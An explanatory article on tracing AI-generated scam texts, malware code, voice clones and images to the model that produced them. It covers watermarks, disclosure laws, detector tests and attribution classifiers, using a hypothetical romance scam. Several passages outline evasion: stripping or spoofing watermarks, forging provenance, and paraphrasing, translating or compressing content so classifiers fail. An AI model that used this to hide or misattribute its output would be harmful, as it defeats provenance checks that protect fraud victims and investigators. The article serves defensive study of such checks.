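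OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to images in 2024. On May 19, 2026, it added SynthID to images and previewed a public checker. On July 31, it extended SynthID and the checker to audio, and opened an API so other organizations could build the checker into their own software. It announced text watermarking on October 5.

Whether the scammer's text was marked depends on where he was and which chatbot he used. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU, so messages that Elena's operator generated in Southeast Asia would normally have no mark. Business customers anywhere can turn on text marking for the API, but it is off by default, so the maker of a "dating coach" app would have to turn it on.

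Anthropic has taken a broader approach. According to Information Age, its text watermark is a version of SynthID that it planned to apply to future Claude models first and earlier ones later. InfoQ (2026) reported that the mark covers text from Anthropic's own apps, its API and the cloud companies that offer Claude, and that it doesn't encode the customer's identity. If Elena's operator had used a marked Claude model through a reseller, her messages could still be traced to Anthropic, but the watermark wouldn't identify him.

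In EBU (2026), the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, surveyed the public detectors. The table combines its findings with information from OpenAI's help pages.

| Company | Marks its checker looks for | What the public can check | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID, Content Credentials | Images, audio and video | Missed a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image |
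| OpenAI | SynthID, Content Credentials | Images, audio and PDFs | Can't recognize content made before marking began |
| Meta | Its own watermark, Content Seal | Images, audio and video | Missed some of Meta's own images after cropping |
| ByteDance (TikTok) | Invisible watermarks, Content Credentials | Images and video | May miss files with stripped metadata or weakened marks |

Companies that use SynthID don't necessarily share a detector. OpenAI's public checker looks only for marks linked to OpenAI, and EBU notes that Google's works only on items made with Google's AI, so someone checking an image may have to upload it to several websites. Google and partners including Shutterstock and Snap are testing a detection API that is meant to recognize content from other popular models too. The API also analyzes noise patterns in the pixels, so a positive result doesn't necessarily mean that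 it found a watermark.

Only a small group can run the equivalent check on Elena's texts with OpenAI's detector. The company accepts applications from academic and similar institutions that study text provenance, and treats other uses as outside the program. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Those limitations are a fair reason to worry about teachers accusing students, but restricting access leaves a fraud victim dependent on OpenAI's willingness to run the test.

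Checking a file also doesn't report it. OpenAI doesn't store what people upload to its checker unless the law requires it, so a positive result on Elena's portrait would not start an investigation. The daughter would still have to report the portrait to OpenAI. A bank's fraud team can use the API within its default limits, but OpenAI excludes commercial fraud prevention from its program for higher limits.

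### What California and the EU require

The California AI Transparency Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It covers companies whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in the state and have more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. These companies must offer a free tool that lets people assess whether the company's own system created or altered an image, video or audio file, as the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) sets out.

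The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* also requires these companies to offer users a visible label and to put a hidden disclosure in the content whether or not the user wants one. Where technically feasible, the hidden disclosure must convey the company's name, the system and version, the time and a unique identifier. An investigator would learn much more from this than from a bare watermark. Companies that license a covered system must preserve its disclosure features, according to AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act (2024)* (2024), a summary from a database of AI laws.

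California's duties don't apply to text, as TechInformed points out, so they could help with Elena's face and voice but not her messages. Lawmakers are already considering rewriting several of the requirements.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, as well as audio, images and video, in a form that machines can detect. Systems that came onto the EU market from August 2, 2026, had to comply immediately, while older ones had four more months, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026).

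That grace period ended on December 2, when the marking requirement began to apply to most of the chatbots and image generators that people had been using over the summer. Companies that don't mark their output risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). On the same day, the EU banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

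The law leaves a large gap for chat messages. The EU's voluntary code of practice on marking AI content, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic support, doesn't require watermarks in text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Elena could court Martin for months without sending a message that long. The exemption makes technical sense because detectors would miss most watermarks in such short texts, but it covers the kind of messages romance scams usually rely on.

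### How well the detectors worked

After the August 2 deadline, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, tested the public detectors. They chose thirteen companies whose estimated traffic exceeded California's threshold. These included Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, as well as image tools such as Midjourney, the avatar makers HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio companies ElevenLabs and Suno. They left out Anthropic because it doesn't generate photorealistic images or videos.

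Seven of the thirteen companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the other companies' detectors correctly identified all the images made by its own company's tool. The evaluation consisted of 243 tests.

This is a poor result because the testers knew where each image came from, which a victim doesn't. A detector that misses its own company's images in a planned test will probably miss more of them after a dating site has compressed them. A miss can happen because the generator never marked the image or because the detector failed to read the mark. A company would need to know which part to repair, but testing the whole process from outside can't show this.

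A perfect score also doesn't rule out misses, because each detector would have had only about 40 tests if the 243 were spread evenly over six detectors. A detector that missed nothing in 40 tests could still have a true miss rate of up to about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. A perfect score on a detector's own images also doesn't show how often it would wrongly identify other images as its own.

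The finding is evidence that the seven companies without a detector may be breaking the law, mainly California's. Indicator writes that both laws require a public detector, but also notes that only the 82 companies that signed the relevant section of the EU code agreed to build one. The EU requirement that applies to everyone is to make the content detectable. The traffic figures are also outside estimates, so a company near the threshold might dispute that California's law covers it.

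### Missing marks and forged marks

If the checker finds nothing in Elena's portrait, OpenAI draws no conclusion about whether its tools made it. The image may predate the marking system, come from an unsupported product or have lost its marks through copying. It might also be a photograph, or come from another company's model or a downloaded model whose user had switched marking off. Some people offer tools that they say remove SynthID, and ordinary cropping, compression or paraphrasing can accidentally weaken a watermark.

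An investigator who knows how often marks disappear can learn a little from a negative result. Suppose there is a 50% chance that OpenAI's tools made the portrait, and that 40% of such images lose every mark when they pass through a dating site. A negative result then lowers the chance to about 29%. But the 40% is invented, and the real figure will vary with the site and the way people save the picture, so a negative result is weak evidence until someone measures that figure.

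A positive result can also mislead. OpenAI warns that its marks don't show how much of a file its tools generated, or whether the model was editing something a user had uploaded. Someone could make an abusive picture with another company's model and have ChatGPT retouch the background. The file could have a genuine OpenAI mark, and a victim would reasonably blame OpenAI for the whole picture. Retouching could also put an AI mark on a real photograph that somebody wants to discredit.

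Watermarks and provenance records can also be forged. Dathathri and colleagues list stealing and spoofing among the attacks that threaten text watermarks. An attacker studies a model's marked output, learns enough of the pattern to imitate it, and adds it to text the model never wrote. To forge a company's signature on Content Credentials, an attacker would need the company's private key or a way to trick its software into signing. Someone who signs with a different certificate can still write "OpenAI" in the record, but the check should show that the signature didn't come from OpenAI. This is why OpenAI tells people to look at the issuer before they attribute an image.

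A company named in a mark can check the mark against its own records. If a portrait's Content Credentials indicate that OpenAI generated it at 18:34 on a particular day, OpenAI's staff can look for a matching picture in the logs for that minute. If they don't find one, the credentials may be forged, or OpenAI may have already deleted the logs.

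## Working out which model wrote a text or a piece of code

Elena's messages probably won't have a watermark that anyone can read, because most of them are too short and the operator works outside the EU. The developer has to look for accidental traces of the model instead. The most useful traces don't require any statistics, because the scammer has left the model's name visible.

### Leftover chatbot phrases

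Scammers who produce web pages in bulk sometimes publish a chatbot's output without reading it. *Loose-lipped neural networks and lazy scammers*, published on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes fake pages for users of the KuCoin cryptocurrency exchange that included the words "As an AI developed by OpenAI". On a page imitating another exchange, a chatbot's apology was in the meta tags, which search engines read but visitors normally don't see.

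A leftover phrase can also reveal part of the conversation. A scam page aimed at users of the MetaMask wallet contained an apology for an earlier answer that hadn't met a word-count requirement. The scammer, or a script, had therefore asked for a certain length and already received at least one other answer. A developer could search its logs for a matching exchange.

Other pages included the date when the model's training data ended, such as September 2021 or January 2023. If the chatbot gave the right date, the scammer can't have generated the text before then, which helps narrow down both the time and the model.

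A phrase that names OpenAI is good evidence that one of its models wrote the text, but not proof, because a model that another company trained on ChatGPT's answers might repeat the phrase. Even if an OpenAI model did write it, the user's account may be with another company, since many products use OpenAI's models. One of the scam pages had tags linking to an AI website builder, so that company would be the one to ask about who made the page.

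The words a model overuses are much weaker evidence. OpenAI's models became known for overusing "delve", but plenty of people use it too. Securelist itself calls this approach unreliable, because scammers can replace such words automatically and other models may overuse different ones.

### PROMPTSPY, malware with the model's name in its code

Code can show more exactly which model was used. In February 2026, researchers at the security company ESET found PROMPTSPY, Android malware that lets its operators watch and control a victim's phone. Someone in Argentina had uploaded samples to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files.

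The malware PROMPTSPY uses Google's Gemini for one small task: locking the malicious app in the phone's list of recent apps, which makes it harder to close. The steps differ from phone to phone, so the malware sends Gemini a description of everything on the screen, and Gemini returns where to tap. This repeats until Gemini's output confirms that the app is locked.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that PROMPTSPY's developers wrote the prompt and the choice of model, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, into the code. Nobody could have identified the exact version as confidently from a few paragraphs of prose.

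The malware also needs an API key, a code that links each request to a customer's account. The operators could send it a new key from their own server, so blocking one key might not have stopped them for long. ESET shared its findings with Google, which says it disabled the assets associated with the activity but doesn't say how many accounts were involved.

The code shows which model PROMPTSPY calls when it runs, but not whether an AI helped to write the malware. ESET concluded with medium confidence that the developers worked in a Chinese-speaking environment, based on debugging notes in simplified Chinese. ESET hadn't seen PROMPTSPY on any of the devices it monitors, so the malware may have been only a proof of concept.

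### How ATLAS compares writing styles

Elena's operator copied and pasted by hand, so there is no code to inspect. If he also deleted the obvious chatbot phrases, the developer has only the style of the messages to work from. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods based on style can give only probabilities.

*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ATLAS that tries to identify which model family, such as GPT or Claude, wrote a text. It relies on a language model's ability to score text it didn't write. A text fits the model well if the model gives high probabilities to the words that appear in it.

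Ko and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. They left its weights unchanged and trained a separate small set of extra weights on each family's writing. This gives, in effect, five versions of the model, each good at predicting what a different family would write next. To test a message, ATLAS scores it under all five and compares the results token by token.

Suppose there are only two families, A and B, and Elena has written "Sleep well my dearest Martin". The probabilities in this example are invented.

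| Word | Probability under A | Probability under B | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 |
| well | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.25 |
| my | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| dearest | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Martin | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.25 |

The simplest method is to multiply the probabilities in each column. The five words together are then about four times as likely under family B as under family A, even though A fits four of them better. The word "dearest" decides the result because it is 1,000 times as likely under B.

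ATLAS limits the effect of any one word. A family scores 1 for a word if no rival gives that word a higher probability. Otherwise, its score is its own probability divided by the rival's, and if several rivals are ahead, ATLAS multiplies those ratios together:

Family's score for a word = product, over all rivals, of min(1, family's probability ÷ rival's probability)

Averaged over the five words, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.40, so A ranks first. "Dearest" still lowers A's score, but by no more than one word's share. ATLAS repeats the calculation with the square root, fourth root and eighth root of each ratio, which make the penalties milder, and averages all four results. A ranks first in all four.

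The limit helps most when a model has changed since training. In a smaller version of the experiment, it raised accuracy on new model versions from 78.2% to 82.8%. A new version may use a few words much more than its predecessor did, and without the limit those words could outweigh everything else in the text.

### How well it works on new subjects and new models

Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on text from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They gave every model the same prompts, such as a headline for a news story, and asked for 90 to 220 words. They trained ATLAS on about 30,000 news stories, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews per model family, all written by the oldest of four versions. The harder tests used patent abstracts and forum questions, text from the three newer versions of each model, or both.

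| Test | ATLAS | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Same subjects, same model versions | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| New subjects | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| New model versions | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| New subjects and new versions | 74.3% | 65.3% |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Older methods also reach the 99% accuracy shown in the first row, but they lose much more accuracy than ATLAS when conditions change, so that figure is weak evidence of how well a method would work in a real investigation. ATLAS's accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on new subjects, but by about 15 on new model versions. Developers release new versions every few months, and a scammer who uses a chatbot app may get the latest one without choosing it.

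The developer can retrain the classifier but must first collect text from each new model. *When New Generators Arrive* (2026) tests ways to add models to an existing classifier one at a time. This is difficult because learning a new model's style can make the classifier worse at recognizing the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

The 74% average also combines very different results for different families. When both the subject and the version were new, ATLAS labeled 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's as Claude. It labeled more than 92% of Claude's texts correctly. The test had equal numbers of texts from each family, so even if ATLAS had recognized every Claude text, no more than about 57% of its "Claude" labels would have been correct. If Anthropic received a scam message labeled "Claude", it would have good reason to search its logs, but the message could easily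 have come from Gemini.

The label also covers a whole family of models. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tried to tell closely related models apart. Their combined method chose correctly between the smaller and larger versions of Llama 3.1 only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### What happens when the right answer isn't on the list

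ATLAS assigns every text to one of its five model families, even if a person wrote it. This limitation matters more than its error rate when many of the texts come from outside those families.

Suppose an investigator uses a classifier with 74% accuracy to sort 1,000 scam texts by model family. The classifier covers five families, and each of them wrote 100 of the texts. People and unlisted models wrote the other 500. Suppose also that the classifier's mistakes are spread evenly, and that it splits the 500 unlisted texts evenly between the five families. The accuracy is close to ATLAS's result on its hardest test, and the other numbers are made up for illustration.

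| Who wrote the texts | Number of texts | Number labeled "family A" |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 100 | 74 |
| The four other listed families | 400 | 26 |
| People and unlisted models | 500 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 |

The 26 in the second row comes from 104 mistakes (26% of 400), a quarter of which were labeled A. Only 74 of the 200 texts labeled A, or 37%, came from A. The label is still useful, because it raises the chance that a text came from A from 10% to 37%. But an investigator who took "74% accurate" to mean that a label is right 74% of the time would overestimate that chance by a factor of two.

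Texts from real unlisted models may not be spread so evenly across the labels. Ko and colleagues built a second version of ATLAS that covered only GPT, Claude and Gemini, then tested it on texts from other companies' models. It attributed 92% of the texts from xAI's Grok-4.7 to GPT, and 85% of those from Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 to Claude. If all 500 unlisted texts in the example came from one model, and the classifier labelled 92% of them "A", only about 13% of the "A" labels would be right.

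An obvious remedy is to let the classifier answer "none of these". Ko and colleagues measured how often none of the three families explained a text better than the unadjusted Qwen model did. This was true of 68% of the texts from Falcon3 and 75% of those from Granite, two small open-weight models, but only 0.2% of those from Grok-4.7. A classifier that used this measure to decide when to answer "none of these" would therefore have mislabelled nearly all of Grok's texts. Ko and colleagues designed the measure to study how models resemble one another, so a purpose-built test might do better.

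One reason an unlisted model can look like a listed one is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. Ko and colleagues checked six distilled models whose makers had named the family they learned from. For each model, ATLAS matched most of the texts (63% to 94%) to the right teacher. One was a small Llama model trained on GPT's output, and ATLAS matched 87% of its texts to GPT. If an operator ran a model like that on his own computer, investigators could end up searching OpenAI's logs for an account that never existed. The resemblance between Grok and GPT doesn't prove that xAI used distillation, and Ko and colleagues don't assume that it did.

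### Why scam messages are harder

To measure how well a method works on real scams, a researcher would have to know which model wrote each message, which scammers don't usually disclose. A developer could collect examples from accounts it has banned, but they would all come from its own models. Research on real scam text therefore mostly measures other things.

Lu, Butler and two colleagues gathered the largest collection for *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), with 175,430 mobile scam exchanges posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. They tested whether language models could recognize the texts as scams, and some models wrongly flagged up to 60.2% of harmless messages. They didn't try to identify which model had written the scams, but their findings about the messages suggest this would be hard.

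Many of the scams followed rigid templates. If a chatbot only fills in a name and a greeting, most of the wording comes from whoever wrote the template. An operator might also generate a script once with Claude and share it with hundreds of others. A classifier could then correctly trace every copy to Claude, even if most of the people sending it never had a Claude account.

Victims also tend to save screenshots, so software has to extract the text from the images. When two of the researchers each checked 100 images, the extracted text was more than 85% accurate. That is good enough for counting types of scam, but a misread word can be very improbable, which could skew a method that relies on word probabilities.

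Modarres and colleagues measured some of the other difficulties separately, using ordinary prompts and one model from each of eight families, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unedited English responses | 81.4% |
| A language model paraphrased the whole response | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased, then stripped of formatting, capitals, punctuation and the opening and closing words | 55.9% |
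| The same heavy editing, with only 50 words of text | About 22% to 27% |
| The original prompt asked the model to rewrite something | 35.9% |
| The classifier learned from English and the test was in Chinese | 39.0% |

The result for rewriting is a particular problem because scammers often use chatbots to polish their own drafts. In a Columbia Engineering article about a 2025 study of malicious email, the lead author said that attackers mainly used AI to reduce typos and grammatical errors. When someone supplies the sentences, the model determines less of the wording, so the text shows less of the model's style. Accuracy was 95.3% when the prompts instead asked for an argument or advice. Elena's replies might therefore be easier to trace if the operator asked the chatbot to compose them than if he asked it to correct his English.

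Ko and colleagues found a similar pattern on another benchmark, which has seven possible models. In one test, the models revised and continued text that people had written, and ATLAS identified the right model only 41.9% of the time, compared with 99.8% for ordinary news articles by the same models. The other methods did worse.

Language makes attribution harder in two ways. A classifier may not have learned how a model writes in the victim's language, and the Chinese result shows how far accuracy can fall when this happens. Modarres and colleagues found that training on the right language helps, so a large developer could partly fix this. But if the operator generates a message in Chinese and runs it through a translation program, the English wording comes from the program, and retraining on English won't recover the model's original wording.

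Some attackers also change the wording on purpose. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 56 studies of AI-written phishing, messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. The techniques tested in those studies include rewriting a message to avoid detection. If the operator uses one model to write Elena's message and another to reword it, the style may point to the second model, and the first model's developer would have no reason to investigate.

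Using more text is the best way to improve the odds of identifying the model. Modarres and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with length, and that the last 50 words of a response were more revealing than the first 50. Martin's daughter could help by exporting the whole conversation. But as with watermarks, combining messages works only if one model wrote them all. Ko and colleagues leave texts with mixed authorship for future work.

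Even a weak match can give the developer a reason to search its own records. Finding the same sentences there would be much stronger evidence than a resemblance in style. The developer would need far more support than any of these accuracy figures provide before telling a court or a newspaper that a rival's model wrote the messages.

### An exploit that some AI model wrote

Showing that an AI wrote something is often much easier than showing which one did. On the test where ATLAS identified the right model family 74% of the time, it correctly flagged 97% of the AI-written texts as AI-written and wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written ones. The human-written texts were patents and forum questions, and a fraudster's chat messages might be harder to judge.

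Researchers can also estimate how common AI writing is without being sure about any single message. Columbia Engineering reported that AI now writes more than half of spam emails. People wrote almost all the spam sent before ChatGPT appeared, so researchers can run a detector on those older emails to see how many false alarms to allow for. OpenAI and Google can't tell from an estimate like this how much of the spam came from their own models. Learning that an AI wrote Elena's messages doesn't narrow down which model it was much either, since Gressel and colleagues found that scam organizations already use language models widely.

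Google had the same difficulty with a piece of code. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, which criminals had planned to use in a mass attack. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning the software's makers didn't yet know about it. It let an attacker who already had a valid password get past two-factor authentication, the second check at login, in a popular tool for managing computer systems.

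The group had high confidence that the criminals used an AI model to help find the flaw and write the exploit. The Python script was full of tutorial-style explanatory comments and had detailed help menus and a tidy textbook layout. It also included an invented score on CVSS, the standard scale security specialists use to rate the severity of flaws. Someone who had just found a secret flaw would have had no official score to copy and little reason to make one up.

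These clues fit many models, because tutorial-style comments and invented details are common in AI-written code. Google didn't believe that the criminals had used Gemini, but it didn't explain why or name another model. It could have searched its own logs, which would be better evidence than the style of the code, but it couldn't have searched other companies' logs.

The same report describes CANFAIL, malware used against Ukrainian organizations. Comments in its code say that certain blocks do nothing, and Google concluded that the attackers had probably asked a language model for harmless filler to disguise the malicious parts. The comments are a convincing sign that the attackers used AI and suggest what they asked for, but they don't show which model it was either.

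A classifier might have gone further than Google did. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) trained programs to recognize which model had written a piece of code, and the best of them reached 95.4% accuracy with five possible models, according to *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026). In one set of tests, removing the comments lowered the accuracy of four classifiers by only 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points, which suggests that much of a model's style remains in the code even if an attacker deletes the comments.

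*Code Fingerprints* (2026) also found consistent differences between the code of four models across four programming languages. Its method tries to separate what the task requires from what the model adds, since two programs that do the same job will look alike whichever model wrote them.

But these tests also use a fixed list of models. Criminals may combine code from several sources or scramble it to get past antivirus software. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) lists scrambled code and malware among the problems researchers still need to work on, and warns that if models' coding styles converge, even telling model families apart may become difficult.

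Google was able to act on the exploit without knowing which model the criminals had used. It told the software's maker about the flaw, and the two companies worked together to disrupt the campaign, possibly before anyone had used the exploit. The company whose model helped write the exploit may still not know that its model was involved, and the criminals' account could still be open.

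## Working out which model made a voice clone or an image

If Elena's portrait and voice message have no readable watermark, the developer can look for fingerprints instead. These are small regularities that speech and image generators leave in a sound or in the texture of a picture, usually too faint for people to notice. A trained program can find them in a clean file, but phone lines, messaging apps and dating sites remove much of the fine detail it depends on, so it may fail on the copy a victim has.

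### The Biden robocall of January 2024

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received an automated call in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It urged them to skip that week's primary and save their votes for November. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs...* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) describes how Bloomberg News tried to find out which company's technology had produced the voice. The reporters got a copy of the recording from the state attorney general's office and ran it through ElevenLabs' public classifier, which is meant to recognize the company's own output. The classifier gave a 2% likelihood that the recording was made with ElevenLabs' technology. Other tools classified the voice as fake but couldn't identify its source.

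Pindrop, a company that sells voice-fraud detection, got further with a 39-second clip. *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, by its chief executive, Balasubramaniyan (2024), describes the analysis. Pindrop's software filtered out silence, noise and music, then reduced the sound to 8,000 samples per second, which keeps only frequencies below 4,000 hertz, much as a phone line does. It split the clip into 155 segments of a quarter of a second and scored each from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). The score fell below Pindrop's threshold of 0.3 after two seconds and stayed there. The signs of synthesis were strongest in phrases full of "f" and "s" sounds, and weak in "What a bunch of malarkey", which Biden says often.

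To find the clip's source, Pindrop used what it calls a "fakeprint", a list of numbers that represents the artifacts in synthetic speech. It compared the clip's fakeprint with those of 122 text-to-speech (TTS) systems and estimated a 99% likelihood that the clip came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components".

Pindrop then ran its cleaned copy through the ElevenLabs classifier and got 84%. Bloomberg got the same figure with that copy. Neither the call nor the classifier had changed, so the jump from 2% to 84% came from the cleaning. An investigator who had stopped at the first result would have ruled out the right company. Balasubramaniyan told Bloomberg that the phone recording was harder to analyze because it had lost metadata and some of the sound, and a moderator on ElevenLabs' support channel said the classifier needed the raw file.

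Siwei Lyu, a media forensics researcher at the University at Buffalo, analyzed a copy separately and also concluded that ElevenLabs' software had probably made it. But Lyu used ElevenLabs' classifier too, so the two analyses overlap. Balasubramaniyan's article doesn't give an error rate for the 99% figure, such as how often the method attributes a clip to ElevenLabs when another company's system made it. Pindrop had a commercial reason to show that it could do what NBC News had called nearly impossible.

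ElevenLabs' own records provided better confirmation. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company had traced the audio to its creator and suspended the account. Bloomberg published the report on January 27, two days after Pindrop's analysis. ElevenLabs said it couldn't comment on specific incidents. Customers needed a credit card to clone a voice, so the company may have had the creator's payment details, though it wasn't clear whether ElevenLabs gave them to the New Hampshire authorities.

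The audio couldn't show who had ordered the call. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's primary challenger Dean Phillips, admitted hiring a New Orleans street magician to make it, according to Biometric Update's *Maker confesses to Biden audio deepfakes flagged by Pindrop*. Kramer said making the audio took less than half an hour. The Federal Communications Commission later fined him $6 million, and in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges. Because he had admitted arranging the call, neither case depended on which model had made the voice.

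### How a voice classifier recognizes an unknown system

Researchers have since published methods that outsiders can check. *Anchoring the Unknown* (Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues, 2026) describes one that can trace a clip to a known speech system or indicate that it came from none of them.

The method starts with Wav2Vec2-BERT, a model trained on 4.5 million hours of speech that turns each clip into 1,024 numbers. Neamtu and colleagues trained a small layer to transform those numbers so that clips from the same system end up close together. Training pulls each clip toward a learned reference point for its own system, called a proxy, and pushes it away from the other systems' proxies.

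To trace a new clip, the program measures its similarity to every proxy and subtracts the highest similarity from 1 to get a distance. Suppose Elena's voice message has a similarity of 0.92 to system A and 0.40 to system B, and the threshold is a distance of 0.30. The nearest proxy is A, at a distance of 0.08, so the program names A. If the highest similarity had been 0.55, the distance would have been 0.45 and the answer would have been "unknown". (These numbers are invented.)

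Neamtu and colleagues used clips from 140 systems in 51 languages and merged versions of the same system, which left 130 classes. They trained a program to recognize 110 of these, and it identified the correct class for 99.76% of new clips from them. They used ten of the other classes to set a threshold for rejecting clips from unknown systems, and the last ten to test it. At a threshold that rejects 95% of clips from unknown systems, the program also wrongly rejects 2.04% of clips from known ones.

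If an investigator has 1,000 synthetic voice clips, 700 from known systems and 300 from unknown ones, those rates give the following result.

| Where the clips came from | Clips | Program names a known system | Program answers "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known systems | 700 | 686 | 14 |
| Unknown systems | 300 | 15 | 285 |

The 14 rejected clips are missed chances to find a source. The 15 in the second row are more serious errors, because the program attributes each to a system that did not make it. It would also attribute about two of the 686 to the wrong system, so about 17 of its 701 attributions would be wrong, or about 2.4%.

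The number of false attributions may be higher. Neamtu and colleagues also report precision and F1, two other measures of how well the program flags unknown systems. Together, these imply that it caught only about 91% of the clips from unknown systems in the final test. At that rate, it would attribute about 26 of the 300 clips to systems that didn't make them, rather than 15. A threshold that works for one set of ten unknown systems also may not work for another.

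As with text, the result also depends heavily on how many of the clips come from known systems. If only 100 of the 1,000 did, nearly a third of the names the program gave would be wrong, or about 45% with the 91% rate.

Merging versions also made the task easier. When Neamtu and colleagues treated each version as a separate source, the program wrongly rejected 9.59% of known clips, or 67 out of 700.

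### What compression does to a voice

Neamtu and colleagues leave real-world recordings and deliberate attacks for future work. Both matter for the voice message on Martin's phone, which an app has compressed and a scammer may have altered.

*Clean Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Provenance Robustness* (Shi, 2026) measured how compression affects several attribution methods, including a smaller version of the Proxy-Anchor method. Scores run from 0 to 100 and average performance over the possible sources. In one of the two datasets, a classifier using features from the speech model WavLM scored about 92 on clean clips. After the clips were compressed to very low-quality MP3s, at 8 kilobits per second, it scored about 21, no better than guessing among the four possible sources.

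The loss depended on the format and its settings. In the same dataset, WavLM lost less than three points when Shi used Opus, a common format for voice calls and messages, at 16 kilobits per second. In the other dataset, a classifier using a different speech model lost 61 points with Opus at 6 kilobits per second. The smaller Proxy-Anchor method lost up to 63 points in one dataset and 54 in the other, so using a more sophisticated classifier didn't solve the problem.

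Shi's tests had only three to five possible sources and compressed each clip once. They didn't include real phone calls or voice messages forwarded between apps. The drop in accuracy may be different for Martin's recording, but it was large enough in the tests that 99% accuracy on clean files is not a reliable estimate of accuracy on a compressed clip.

Phone audio is also harder to attribute. When Shi removed everything above 4,000 hertz, performance fell by about 15 points more than the general loss of sound quality would predict. Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*. Their classifier compares parts of a clip with stored examples from its training data, so they could see which sounds it relied on. For 38 of 44 families of speech systems, the most useful example was centered above 3,000 hertz. A traditional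 phone line carries almost nothing above 3,400 hertz, so it would remove many of those cues. Pindrop's choice to analyze the robocall at phone quality therefore makes sense, because a method that learns from phone-quality sound has to use cues that a phone line carries.

### New voice systems and close relatives

Negroni and colleagues also tested their classifier on 11 families of speech systems added to the dataset after the ones it had learned. On average, it rejected about 69% of clips from these families as unknown, compared with 91% to 95% in the Proxy-Anchor study. The two studies used different systems, so the gap doesn't show which method is better. But testing on systems added later is closer to what an investigator faces.

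The average combines very different results. The classifier rejected 94% of the clips from a system called MiniCPM-o-2.6 but only 2.4% of those from Veena. It attributed 99.7% of Veena's clips to a version of another system, Orpheus. Negroni and colleagues think the classifier is detecting a real similarity between the two, because both use a Llama language model with three billion parameters. An investigator who tested a hundred Veena clips would get the same wrong answer almost every time, and might mistake this consistency for proof. Testing more clips reduces random errors but not systematic ones like this.

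Closely related models can be impossible to tell apart. Negroni and colleagues' classifier identified the right family of models 99.65% of the time but the exact model only 88% of the time. Firc, Lička and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Pairwise Verification in Synthetic Speech Source Tracing*, trained programs to distinguish between two specific models. For the large and mini versions of a system called Parler, which had learned from the same recordings, the error rate was 49%, about the same as guessing. The error rate was only 2% for two versions of another system, Bark, that had learned from different recordings.

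This suggests that some classifiers partly recognize the voices and recordings a system learned from, rather than the system itself. Firc and colleagues cite earlier work in which a score fell from about 0.99 to 0.74 when every system used the same speaker. When Negroni and colleagues trained on English and tested on 38 other languages, accuracy dropped to about 61%, but much of the drop came from four families whose English training clips all had one speaker. Without those families, accuracy was about 89%. In a cloning case, the scammer chooses whose voice to copy, so an investigator can't rely on the speaker to identify the system.

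An investigator could instead ask whether the same system made two clips, without trying to name it. This might help connect Elena's voice message with one that another victim received. Negroni, Salvi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes*, using systems their program hadn't been trained on. At the threshold where false matches and missed matches were equally common, the error rate was 10.5% on one dataset and between 26% and 31% on two others. In a separate test, shortening the clips from four seconds to half a second raised the error rate from 14.5% to 24.9%. Even a correct match would be weak evidence that one scammer made both messages, because many unrelated people use the same popular voice tools.

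### Finding an image's source in small patches

The portrait gives investigators more evidence, because even a small part of a picture can reveal which model made it. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) describes a method called Raw-Patch Attribution (RPA), which needs only the picture, not the prompt or access to the generator.

RPA cuts the picture into squares of 64 by 64 pixels. A neural network with about six million parameters, very small by current standards, gives each square a score for every generator on its list. RPA then averages each generator's scores across the squares and picks the generator with the highest average. Suppose three squares of Elena's portrait give generator A scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 3.0, and generator B scores of 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5. B scores higher on the second square, but A's average is 1.8 and B's is 1.0, so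 RPA picks A.

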